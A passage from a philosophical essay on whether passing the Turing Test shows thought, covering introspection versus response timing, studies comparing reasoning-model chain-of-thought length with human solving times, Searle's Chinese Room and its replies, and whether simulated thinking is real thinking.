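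An experimenter can also ask people to describe the steps in their thinking. Buller recounts a dispute over whether such descriptions are reliable. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments on problem solving, word associations and preferences, and found that people often failed to mention things that had demonstrably influenced them. People who had only read a description of an experiment predicted the same explanations that its participants gave. These readers could not have observed the participants' mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants had not observed them either, and that both groups had judged what would plausibly influence someone.

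This conclusion depends partly on the kind of inference in question here, because Nisbett and Wilson inferred from two groups' giving the same answers that both had reached them in the same way. But the participants might have observed their own thoughts and arrived at explanations that outsiders could also guess. The argument is stronger because the participants also left out things that had influenced them, which one would not expect if they could observe how their answers came about.

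Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the criticism does not apply when people deliberately pay attention to what they are doing, because the process then leaves traces in short-term memory that they can report while they work. This defends the method Newell and Simon used with their engineering student, who did not have to explain afterwards what had influenced him. Buller does not think the evidence settles the dispute.

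He also thinks that even accurate reports would leave out too much. Someone solving a logic problem might say she noticed that a certain rule applied to two of the lines. Noticing this is not a basic step, because something must have made her notice it, and many different procedures could have. The reports from Sternberg's students also seem to have been incomplete. They said they silently rehearsed the digits, but people can say digit names to themselves only about a quarter as fast as his students seemed to scan them. Sternberg concluded that rehearsal kept the digits in memory and that the search was a separate process, which the students did not mention.

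Reports and timing therefore tend to be useful for studying different kinds of thinking. People can best describe slow, deliberate thinking, but Buller points out that the time this takes varies greatly from person to person and from day to day, because people get tired, nervous or distracted. Timing works best for quick, automatic processes, which people cannot describe. A conversation involves both kinds of thinking, so neither method alone could show how a person produces a reply.

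### Counting the words of reasoning models

Some recent language models, called reasoning models, write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, which looks rather like a person thinking aloud. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the length of these chains, measured in tokens (the words and parts of words that a model handles as units), with the time people needed for the same problems. MIT News explains that they did not use the models' running times because these depend on the hardware. Buller says psychologists also have to compare steps on one side with time on the other.

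Within four kinds of reasoning task, models tended to write longer chains of thought on the problems that took people longer to answer. They also wrote most on the tasks that took people longest. De Varda and colleagues conclude that the models mirror core features of how complex problems and tasks are for people.

Several researchers published objections, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) takes up the exchange. Replying to Dujmović, one of the critics, de Varda and colleagues called the match "an empirical phenomenon worth explaining", which is a more modest claim than that the models reason as people do. Another objection was that a chain of thought may not faithfully describe the computation that produced the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that its length can account for the effort of human thinking even if the description is unfaithful. This is a reasonable defence of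 their finding, but it means abandoning the idea that the chain of thought shows the model's intermediate steps. Finding those steps would require looking inside the model.

A token is also not a basic step, because producing one takes an enormous number of calculations. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* calls the token count "a coarse proxy" for the amount of computation. The study also varied how much two related OpenAI models were allowed to reason, and this did not change how closely the effort they used matched people's, though the result may not hold for other models.

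Other studies have tested how far the match extends:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) | Problems about finding the best explanation, allowing for the length of each problem | Tokens and human times still rose together |
| *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) | Fifty invented words | No general match, though one model, o4-mini, showed a positive relation |
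| Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* | Different problems, and then repeated attempts at the same problem | People and models agreed across problems but diverged within them |

The correction for problem length in the study of explanations was necessary because longer problems take longer to read. Length alone correlated strongly with people's times (r = 0.67), so without the correction, a match between people and models might have shown only that both had more text to process.

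Wang's result matters most for whether people and models use the same process. Both register that a problem is hard, but people then tend to disengage, while models tend to persist. Both tendencies can produce the same correlation across easy and hard problems, so a researcher can see the difference only by comparing responses to the same problem. As with Sternberg's straight line, two different processes fit the same pattern of results, and a more specific measurement separates them.

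Pylyshyn recommended comparing the parts of a task as well as the whole. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues did this in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), using a task in which a player gathers evidence and then draws a conclusion from it. When models wrote out their reasoning, they drew conclusions more like people do, but they still gathered evidence differently.

### Predicting people without working like them

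Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur specifically to predict what people do. They took Llama, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on people's choices in psychology experiments.

Binz and colleagues then tested whether Centaur could predict response times as well as choices. They relied on Hick's law, which holds that people take longer to respond when their response is more uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is 1 bit when someone is equally likely to choose either of two options, and about 0.08 bits when they are 99 per cent likely to choose one of them. The researchers calculated entropies from Centaur's predicted choices and used them to fit nearly four million human response times. The fit accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, compared with 75 per cent for Llama without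 the extra training and 77 per cent for existing psychological models. These figures also include variation that the analysis attributed to differences between groups in the data, so the gaps between the three figures are more informative than the 87 per cent.

This result is impressive because Centaur's extra training was on choices, while the test was on response times. But Centaur does about the same amount of calculation to predict an easy choice as a hard one, and a separate formula turns its uncertainty into a time. So it can help to predict that a person will hesitate without going through anything like hesitation itself.

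The cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin have used formal logic to set out the reasoning that leads from such successes to claims about the mind. If a model works as people do, it will predict their behaviour. The model does predict their behaviour. It does not follow that the model works as people do, just as a wet street does not prove that it has rained. Guest and Martin are mainly concerned with neural networks, but they think any comparison between a theory and the brain risks this error if it has the same form.

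A failed prediction is more informative than a successful one. If a model must show a certain pattern to work as people do, and it doesn't, then either it works differently or one of the other assumptions is wrong. Sternberg used this reasoning to reject the hypothesis that a search stops at the first match. A successful prediction is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely a wrong theory would have been to fail. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) calls agreement with the data poor evidence if the method was "practically incapable of finding flaws" in the claim. Finding some correlation with human times is an easy test to pass, because almost any system that does more work on harder problems would show one. Wang's comparison within the same problem was a harder test, and the models did not pass it.

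A failure of this kind is not evidence that a machine does not think. Block's Martians would probably fail the same tests, since their minds work differently from ours. Success on a single task would not show that a machine thinks, either. A short program could compare a test digit with every digit in a list and answer only after reaching the end, even if it found a match earlier. If Sternberg was right, the program would search its list as his students searched their memories, and its response times would rise in a straight line like theirs. Few people would conclude that it was thinking. Sternberg already knew that his students could think, and he was trying to find out how they did one small part of it.

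## Does the Chinese Room refute both strong readings?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that no program is enough for thought, whether it searches a short list or passes the Turing Test. He makes his case by imagining that he runs such a program himself.

### The thought experiment

Searle was responding to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story never states this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the machine understood the story. They also thought its program explained how people understand stories, which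 comes close to saying that people use the same process.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, purely by their shapes. A third batch comes with more rules, which he follows to work out which Chinese symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules a program.

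Eventually, the programmers write such good rules, and he follows them so well, that nobody can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. The same people also give him English stories and questions, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese stories, while he does understand the English ones.

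Łupkowski treats the rulebook as another store of ready-made answers, like the lookup-table machine. Searle's argument is more general. He says that a person could follow any formal principles put into the program without understanding the Chinese. So the fact that a complete table of conversations would not fit in the universe does not answer his argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

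1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" matters because a native speaker of Chinese who followed the rules in the room would understand the stories, though not by following the rules.

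Searle later put the room to work in a broader argument about syntax and semantics. Syntax concerns the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, while semantics concerns what they mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives his 1990 version:

1. Programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
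4. Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

The room supports the third premise. The man in it has all the syntax he needs, but he doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger".

### From programs to the Turing Test

In his 2009 essay in the collection edited by Epstein and colleagues, Searle says that his refutation of strong AI also refutes both strong readings of the test. Against the Strong reading, he argues that the Chinese Room is an example of the right behaviour without understanding, so understanding cannot simply be the behaviour.

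A behaviourist might answer that the man does not behave entirely like a Chinese speaker, since he cannot say what the Chinese story was about when asked in English. This answer may save behaviourism but not the Strong Turing Test, because it relies on behaviour outside the typed conversation. The behaviourist could instead say that the whole room, not the man, is conversing in Chinese, an objection Searle answers separately.

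Computer functionalists who hold the Modified Strong reading think the inner thought process is a program. But the man in the room goes through every step of the program and still doesn't understand Chinese. If that is right, the program is not the thought process they were looking for, and passing the test does not prove that such a process is present.

Searle concludes that a system can behave intelligently "without having any inner mental processes whatever". The room does not quite show this, because it contains a man who is reading English and thinking about rules. At most, it shows that a system can pass the test without understanding the conversation. To show that a system can pass without any thought, we have to replace the man with a mechanism and accept Searle's claim that the mechanism has nothing relevant that the man lacked. That claim is plausible, but we can no longer check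 it by imagining ourselves in the mechanism's place.

The Chinese Room does not refute the Weak reading, because Searle's story depends on it. The man must successfully imitate a Chinese speaker for there to be a mismatch between what he does and what he understands.

Searle was more cautious in 1980 about whether people use programs like Schank's. He wrote that he had not ruled out such a program as part of the explanation of how people understand English. A machine that understands nothing cannot be carrying out the whole process by which people understand, but it might share some of the steps.

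### The same program in different machines

Searle also tries to explain why a program could not be enough. Computer scientists count two machines as running the same program if they go through the same formal steps, so "same implemented program", in Searle's 2009 terms, defines a class of systems independently of their physics. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, described how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and some small stones. A program for understanding stories could in principle run on that, on water pipes, or on a person with a pencil.

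So if running a program is enough for understanding, everything in that class must understand. Searle thinks the stones and pipes plainly do not. When a particular machine does have a mind, he argues, something other than the program must produce that mind, because the program as such can bring about only its own next state. While he does long division, for example, his brain makes him conscious, but it would do so even if he weren't dividing.

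Searle answers the objection that the brain, too, consists of simple units, since each neuron either fires or does not. He says an ordinary digital computer falls short because it is "not enough of a machine": its 0s and 1s are abstract symbols and cause nothing, whereas neurons firing are physical events that cause consciousness.

Searle is right that a power that depends on a particular material can't come from the program alone, because the program doesn't specify the material. But membership in some classes guarantees a power whatever the members are made of. People can make clocks out of brass gears or quartz crystals, and every working clock tells the time. So Searle still has to show that understanding is unlike telling the time, and for that he relies on our judgement about the pipes and the room.

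### Does the whole room understand?

The most common reply is that the man is only part of the system, just as a central processor is only part of a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The system also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that a part's lack of understanding does not logically imply that the whole lacks it.

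David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, makes a stronger case. He argues that a running program may create a mind distinct from both the man in the room and the equipment. Suppose someone outside asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. If the program also answers questions in Korean, whoever answers in Korean might have different memories and deny knowing any Chinese. The room would then seem to contain two people, neither of them Searle. On this view, we should expect Searle not to understand Chinese, because the mind that understands it would not be his.

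Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the data, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He still would not understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system would not either.

If someone insists that a second subsystem inside the man understands Chinese, Searle asks what reason there is to believe in it. The only reason he can find is that the man passes the Turing Test in Chinese, but the dispute is about whether passing is enough to show understanding. He also objects that, by the same reasoning, his stomach would have understanding, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

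Memorising the rules does not fully meet Copeland's objection. Copeland notes that parts of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball even if the person could not, so something inside a man may be able to do what he cannot. The stomach is also a poor comparison, because stomachs do not hold conversations. Searle is still right that his critics cannot use the successful conversation as their only evidence that the system understands, but the man's ignorance does not prove that the system does not understand.

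### Would a robot understand?

Most people know what hamburgers are because they have seen or eaten them. The symbols in the room have no such connection with food. Some critics therefore concede that neither the man nor even the whole room understands Chinese, but they think a computer could if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. This reply relies on theories of meaning on which a symbol can mean "hamburger" because hamburgers cause the robot to use it in the right way.

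Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the robot's camera, and some that he sends out move its legs. He doesn't know this and only has more symbols to process. He adds that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for cognition, since the robot also needs causal relations with the outside world.

In 1980, the philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that running the brain's program is not enough by itself to produce thought, but he believed Searle had ruled out only one way of connecting symbols to the world. A man in a robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between a camera and a symbol, and another kind might work. Searle's answer also depends on what the man knows, but if a symbol gets its meaning from its causes, it can have that meaning even if nobody inside the robot knows what those causes are.

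### Would a simulated brain understand?

Suppose instead that the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Defenders of this machine ask how we can deny that it understands and still say that she does.

Searle replaces the machine with a large network of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse, and the man in the room looks up which valves to open and close. After he has turned the right ones, a Chinese answer comes out. Searle finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern in which neurons fire but leaves out their power to cause mental states. He also finds the appeal to brain simulation an odd reply for supporters of strong AI to make, because they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain.

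The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland took a related position in *Scientific American* in 1990. They agreed that the original room does not understand Chinese, but blamed the kind of computation it uses. A brain has many simple units working at once, and no one should expect any single unit to understand what the whole is doing. Searle responded by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a few of the rules. He thought it obvious that they did not understand Chinese, individually or as a group.

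To show how such judgements can go wrong, the Churchlands imagine someone waving a magnet in a dark room. No light appears, so the person concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. Perhaps understanding is just as hard to recognise in a man slowly turning valves. This is a good reason to distrust a quick judgement about the pipes. But physicists had strong independent evidence about light, and nobody has a comparably successful theory of understanding on which to base a different judgement about the pipes.

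### Is a running program only syntax?

The philosopher David Chalmers questions whether "syntax" is the right word for what happens inside a computer. He parodies the argument about syntax and semantics by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody's conclusion is false because the argument overlooks the difference between a written recipe and one that someone carries out. A written program likewise does nothing by itself, but when a computer runs it, one voltage causes another in an organised way. According to Chalmers, the right causal organisation always comes with a mind, whatever the machine is made of.

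Searle partly anticipated this objection in 1980. He granted that an implemented program causes its own next stage, but said that any other causal powers belong to the particular machine, and that another machine could run the same program without them.

Chalmers's cake analogy also supports Searle more than Chalmers might like. A recipe lists ingredients as well as steps, and following the steps with sand instead of flour would not produce a cake. A program lists no ingredients, so Chalmers needs a further reason to think that the organisation alone is enough.

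In the 1990s Searle added that whether something is computing depends on an observer. One could match the changing positions of the molecules in a wall to the steps of WordStar, an early word processor, and by that standard the wall would be running WordStar. If anything can count as running a program, no one can explain minds by saying that they run one. Chalmers and Block reply that a program also determines what a machine would have done with a different input. If someone presses K instead of J, a computer running WordStar shows a K. Nothing similar is true of the wall, so it isn't running the program. This seems a good answer, though it shows only that running a program is a real physical fact about a machine, not that running one produces understanding.

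In Chalmers's positive argument, surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour and the brain's organisation never change. If silicon could not support consciousness, the person's experience would have to fade while everything else stayed the same. Chalmers finds this too implausible to believe, and infers that experience would remain.

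In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*, Searle (1997) replies that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. If brain processes cause consciousness and the chips lack the necessary powers, then consciousness could fade without any change in organisation. He also mentions patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome who are conscious but completely paralysed. This example is weaker because the disease mainly damages nerves outside the brain and leaves most of the brain's organisation intact.

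The exchange is about consciousness, but the Chinese Room argument is about the man's lack of understanding. Searle connects the two by arguing that only a system capable of consciousness can have any mental states. Someone who thinks a machine could understand Chinese without feeling anything will reject that step, so the argument about fading experience won't show them whether the machine understands.

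### Which replies would make a pass conclusive again?

Even if one of these replies is sound, passing the test may still not be conclusive proof of thought. To restore the Modified Strong reading, a critic must show that every machine able to pass has thought processes, and most of the replies support much narrower conclusions.

Copeland and Cole argue only that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not rule out that something in the room understands it. If they are right, Searle loses his counterexample, but an interrogator still has no proof that a passing machine thinks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil goes further and holds that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese would have to understand it. That would restore the Modified Strong reading. But Block's lookup table has the same apparent capacity, so Kurzweil would have to say that it understands too. Even then, a pass would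 prove only that cognition is present, since the table plainly does not use the human process.

The robot reply counts against the Modified Strong reading, because supporters of the reply agree with Searle that a computer with no connection to the world could give perfect answers without understanding them. Harnad offers a way around this by asking whether any machine could pass without drawing on sensory and motor abilities. If none could, passing would also be evidence of those abilities. GPT-4.5 has since passed a short test without a robot body, although it learned from text by people who have bodies.

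The replies about simulated brains and causal structure would block Searle's refutation, but they would not make a pass conclusive. They imply that a machine with the right program or organisation would understand. As with Moore's sealed machines, however, an interrogator cannot tell from the answers whether a machine has that program or organisation.

### Three conclusions

People draw at least three different conclusions from the Chinese Room:

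- Passing the Turing Test is not conclusive proof of thought.
- Running a program is not by itself sufficient for understanding.
- No computer understands anything.

Searle's claim that a pass is not conclusive is the best supported of the three. It does not depend on the room alone, since the two engines and the lookup table also support it. Some of his opponents accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Herbert Simon, who helped create the General Problem Solver, and his co-author Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that some computers already understand language. Yet they agreed that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that any program that passes the test must understand. They thought one has to look at how a particular program connects words with things to tell whether it understands.

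Searle also asserts that no program is sufficient by itself for understanding. This is trivially true of a program that nobody runs, because it does nothing. The interesting claim is that a machine could run any program and still understand nothing. The room makes this plausible but does not prove it. The argument works only if the man's failure to understand Chinese shows that the whole system doesn't understand it either, and Searle's critics have given good reasons to doubt this.

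The Chinese Room does not show that no computer understands, and Searle says so. In 2009 he distinguished two meanings of "Can a computer think?" He agreed that something can both compute and think, giving himself as an example, but denied that computing is enough for thinking. He had already written in 1980 that people are digital computers in the sense that one can correctly describe them as running programs. He also allowed that engineers might one day build a thinking machine, and objected only to calling this a success for strong AI if something besides the program produced the thinking.

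Searle denies that computers sold in shops can think, but to reach that conclusion he needs another premise, that their hardware lacks whatever powers of the brain produce thought. He supports this premise mainly by pointing to how engineers designed the machines, the same reason he gives for denying that his adding machine thinks. But a machine can have properties its designers did not intend, and nobody knows exactly which powers of the brain produce thought.

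In his review of Chalmers, Searle says that an artificial brain might use silicon chips or even vacuum tubes, provided it at least equals the brain's "threshold capacity to cause consciousness". He compares it to a diesel engine, which can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine if it is equally powerful. So he accepts that a machine could think through a different mechanism. But Searle offers no way to measure a machine's capacity for consciousness comparable to measuring an engine's power at the shaft.

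## Is simulated thinking real thinking?

Searle has a shorter argument against strong AI that does not need the Chinese Room. A computer can simulate digestion, but nobody expects it to digest a pizza, so nobody should expect a computer to think just because it simulates thinking. In his essay in the collection edited by Epstein and colleagues, he writes that simulating a brain on a computer no more produces a working brain than simulating a heart pumps blood.

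These examples show that simulating something does not always produce it, but they don't show that it never does. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator multiplying 7 by 8 produces 56, and its answer is as good as the calculator's. So it matters whether thinking is more like pumping blood or multiplying.

### Storms, hearts and sums

A weather program stores numbers for things like air pressure and temperature at many places and uses equations to update them. When a simulated storm reaches a town, the program's rainfall figure for the town goes up, but the town stays dry. Rain wets people because it is water, and the program contains only a description of water. But when a computer does arithmetic and gets 56, the number in its memory is the answer itself rather than a description of it, and anyone can use it to pay a bill.

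A computer model of a heart may correctly predict how much blood the heart will pump, but it pumps none itself. A mechanical heart does pump blood, although it contains no muscle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether such a device simulates a heart or is a heart made of a different material, and whether people with artificial legs walk or only simulate walking. Searle accepts the mechanical heart and objects only to treating the computer model as if it were a pump. He compares asking whether something other than a brain could produce consciousness to asking whether something other than a heart could pump blood.

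Chalmers has proposed a general rule that a simulation of a thing can be a real instance of it if being that thing is an "organizational invariant", meaning it depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another. If someone replaced the beads of an abacus with voltages that affected one another in the corresponding way, the result could still add, but doing the same to the droplets in a storm would produce something that was not wet. Chalmers thinks that having a mind, like adding, is an organizational invariant. Even if he is right, passing the test would not prove that a machine thinks, because a conversation does not reveal how the machine is organised.

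### The adding machine and the steam drill

Searle's adding machine does sums better than the best mathematicians, but he denies that it thinks about them. He points out that people typically build such machines to get the results without the mental effort a person would need.

One can reply that the machine calculates, even if it does not think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle and the philosopher Fred Dretske deny that it even calculates. They hold that people do the adding and use the machine as a tool.

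Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If a high voltage means "true", the circuit computes whether both inputs are true. If a low voltage means "true", it computes whether at least one input is true. Nothing in the circuit determines which interpretation is correct. But once people have chosen one, the circuit gets the answer right or wrong without their help. A shopkeeper who cannot multiply can still get the right total from a cash register, and it would be odd to say that she did the multiplying.

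In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981), three students argue about whether simulated thinking is real thinking. Pat, a biology student, doubts that a cash register really calculates, because it understands nothing. Sandy, a philosophy student who defends the test, agrees that a cash register does not feel what a schoolchild feels when doing arithmetic. But Sandy argues that if calculating required such feelings, engineers would need a very complicated program to do any genuine calculation, and the program would sometimes get careless and doodle on its paper.

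Sandy then adapts an argument of Dennett's. If cash registers cannot really calculate because they only spin their gears, then they cannot really spin their gears either, because they only follow the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, people could not calculate, since all that happens in their heads is neurons firing. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a mechanical description of a machine rules out every other description. But it does not establish which other descriptions are true, such as that a cash register calculates but does not forecast the weather.

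The adding machine example therefore gives Searle's opponents only limited support. A machine that simulates adding really does add, so a simulation can be the real thing. But a machine can apparently add without thinking, and perhaps it can converse without thinking too.

The philosopher Keith Gunderson made a similar point in 1964 using the story of John Henry, who in American folklore drilled railway tunnels by hand and raced against a steam drill. Gunderson observed that the drill's success showed that digging tunnels does not require muscles, not that the drill had them. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), in *Turing Test*, count him among the critics who think that a machine's internal processing matters in deciding whether it is intelligent.

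Like Searle's two engines, the drill analogy doesn't settle whether thought corresponds to the muscle or to the digging. We also know that the drill has no muscles because we know what muscles are and can look for them, but nobody can yet look for thought in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for the view that behaviour like ours does not require understanding. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so if creatures that only simulated understanding would have behaved just as well, it is puzzling that real understanding evolved. But understanding may have been the means that evolution happened to find. Similarly, animals evolved muscles rather than steam engines, which can do some of the same work, because they had no way of growing an engine.

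### Two senses of "simulation"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "simulation". Grinnell College's *Another Objection to the Turing Test* (2007) describes Copeland's distinction between two senses of it. In the first sense, a simulation "lacks essential features" of what it simulates. Magritte's painting of a pipe is an example, since nobody can smoke it. In the second sense, a simulation is exactly like the original except that it came about in an unusual way. Laboratory-made coal would be an example if it matched mined coal in every other respect. Searle's artificial cream is a simulation in the first sense, and his artificial dye in the second.

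Copeland uses the distinction to argue that people who dismiss a machine's thinking as just a simulation have assumed what they were supposed to prove, that the machine lacks something essential. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies only on comparisons with simulated storms and digestion. It is less fair to Searle, who has a separate argument, the Chinese Room, that something essential is missing. His opponents also need an argument that the machine is like the laboratory coal.

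The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another mistake that Copeland finds in Searle's reasoning. Both men accept that a simulation may lack properties that the original has, such as the wetness of a storm. Copeland thinks Searle overlooks this when he argues that a network of neurons would not understand Chinese because a man simulating the network would not.

### Can a simulated storm be a storm?

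Hofstadter also has Chris, a physics student, say that simulating a hurricane does not flood the machine room. Another student, Sandy, mentions that Dennett makes a similar point in *Brainstorms*, so a person can accept it and still believe that machines could think.

Sandy replies that a detailed enough program could include simulated people, and the simulated rain would drench them. Chris answers that the storm would not be wet, even if it seemed wet to them. Sandy's reply also depends on the question the students are trying to answer, whether a simulated mind is a real one, because rain can seem wet to simulated people only if they have experiences.

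Sandy also argues that people recognise a hurricane by its effects and its pattern, such as a spiral with an eye, rather than by some hidden essence. Scientists often stretch a concept to cover new cases with the same pattern, as when astrophysicists speak of "starquakes" on neutron stars. Chris objects that Sandy is stretching the word "be" instead of the word "hurricane". Sandy eventually admits that calling a simulated hurricane a hurricane is rather silly, but is tempted to take this back when considering a simulation of every atom in the storm.

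Sandy's better argument is that thought, unlike a storm, is an abstract pattern of activity that already occurs in billions of physically different brains. Those differences do not make one person's thinking more genuine than another's. Sandy asks how anyone could deny that the same kind of activity in a new medium was thinking. But all those brains consist of living cells, so while their variety shows that many details of a brain do not matter, it leaves open whether the cells do.

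Pat then asks how anyone could tell whether the same kind of activity was happening in a machine. Sandy answers that the Turing Test reveals it, and Chris objects that the test measures only external behavior. Sandy compares the test to a particle accelerator, which physicists use to study things too small to see by firing particles at them. Physicists can do this because they have a theory of how different targets scatter particles, but nobody has a comparable theory of which inner activities produce which conversations.

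### The same mind in different materials

Sandy's argument relies on multiple realisability, the idea that the same mental state can occur in very different materials. Searle attacked a version of this idea, computer functionalism, in his New York Review of Books review of a book that Hofstadter and Dennett had edited.

The usual argument for multiple realisability is about pain. If pain were simply the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, then a creature without them could never be in pain, even if it cried out when injured, nursed the wound and avoided whatever had hurt it. Functionalists think it is a prejudice to rule out pain because of what a creature is made of. The psychologist Steven Pinker recalls a science fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and cannot believe that humans think.

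In biology, different structures often do the same job. Greif, in *Laws of Form and the Force of Function*, distinguishes sharing a function from sharing a structure through common descent. A human hand and a bat's wing contain the same bones, but one is used for grasping and the other for flying. Eyes differ in design and tissue across species, but they all help animals find their way around. A robot's camera can do the same, and so can a bat's echolocation, which uses sound instead of light. If thinking is like finding one's way around, being made of an unfamiliar material doesn't prevent a system from thinking.

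Turing made a related point in his 1952 broadcast, which Greif quotes. He said that the brain has the consistency of cold porridge, and that nobody should conclude that a machine cannot think just because the machine is made of something hard. He wanted to separate the properties of a brain that matter for thinking from those that do not. Few people would say that the brain's consistency matters, but it is much harder to decide whether its chemistry matters, or whether its cells need to be alive.

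Someone who accepts multiple realisability in principle may still expect few examples of it in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dennett as saying that programming is "precisely what could give something a mind". Yet in 1987 he thought it empirically unlikely that the right sorts of programs could run on anything except organic, human brains.

### Does a mind need the right origin?

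In *On the Verisimilitude of Artificial Intelligence*, Vergauwen and González argue that simulating intelligence could never duplicate it, because intelligence is inseparable from its biological origin. They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of identity. Kripke argues that a table made from one block of wood could not have been made from another block or from ice. A table made from either would be a different table, even if it looked the same.

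Vergauwen and González then imagine a kind of Turing Test for violins. A violinist plays a Stradivarius, and a computer program called MESSIAH plays the same pieces through a high-fidelity sound system. The program imitates the noises a player makes and adds an occasional fault. The judges listen through headphones, and most cannot tell which performance comes from the violin. Vergauwen and González conclude that the program has not duplicated the performance of a Stradivarius, because the sound has a different origin.

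But Kripke's argument is about a particular table, while the question about machines is about a kind of thing. A table made of ice would be a different table, but still a table. Similarly, a machine with a different origin could not be Alan Turing, but it might still think. The judges also heard real music, and MESSIAH fails to duplicate the performance only if one asks for the sound of a violin that Stradivari made, a description that already includes the origin.

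Vergauwen and González also say that things of the same kind must share whatever defines that kind, and give the example that human beings must have 46 chromosomes. But people with Down syndrome usually have 47, so even in biology it is easy to mistake a common feature for an essential one. Vergauwen and González still have to show that a biological origin is essential to intelligence, and the violin only illustrates that claim. They also cite Kripke's argument that beings with a different physical constitution from ours could feel pain. Such beings might be biological too, so the argument does not contradict Vergauwen and González's view, but it makes the insistence on biology look less secure. They also agree with Searle that it is an empirical question whether engineers could reproduce the causes of thought in some other way.

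Dretske's theory gives a clearer reason why origin might matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that natural selection and learning are crucial to producing states with genuine content. Suppose lightning struck a swamp and created a perfect copy of a person. Dretske would say that the copy had no beliefs, just as a perfect counterfeit banknote is not money. Many people will find this hard to accept, since the copy could talk about its childhood. Still, the theory does not require a mind to be biological. An adding machine lacks the right history, but a machine that learned might acquire it. So two theories that both treat origin as essential can disagree about the same machine.

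### Which features are essential?

People can agree about how a machine works and still disagree about whether it thinks, because they disagree about what thinking requires. Schank, whose story programs prompted Searle's thought experiment, gave "understand" a technical meaning in 1978, writing that one of his programs understood a story if it could create a linked chain of causes representing what had happened. Searle used the word in its ordinary sense and said that the program's understanding was "zero". The two statements do not conflict, since a program could build such a chain without knowing what a hamburger is. By 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank himself denied that any computer could understand what people told it. He was by then using a stricter standard of understanding than the one he had applied to his old program.

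Philosophers also disagree about whether speed is essential to intelligence. Dennett argues that it is, because a creature that takes too long to work out what is happening around it may die. On this view, the man in the Chinese Room might be too slow to be intelligent even if a fast computer running the same program was intelligent. Tim Maudlin replies that extreme slowness does not prevent a system from thinking. If we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would hardly conclude that we had never understood our own languages. An interrogator can time a machine's replies, provided the experimenters have not added delays, but this cannot show whether speed is essential to intelligence.

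A perfect score on the test would not settle whether a machine thinks. Even if interrogators took the machine for the human every time, in conversations that lasted a year, Vergauwen and González would still say that it had the wrong origin. Searle would still ask whether it had the brain's causal powers, and Chalmers would need to know how its parts were organised. A harder test can rule out some mechanisms, as unpredictable questions rule out a lookup table, but it cannot show which features of the remaining mechanisms make something a thinker. We would need to know that already, just as chemists need to know what coal is before they can test whether a laboratory sample is coal.

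Greif comes to a similar conclusion about function. A machine might really do the same job as some human cognitive ability, but he argues that the Turing Test would not provide the evidence needed to tell whether it does.

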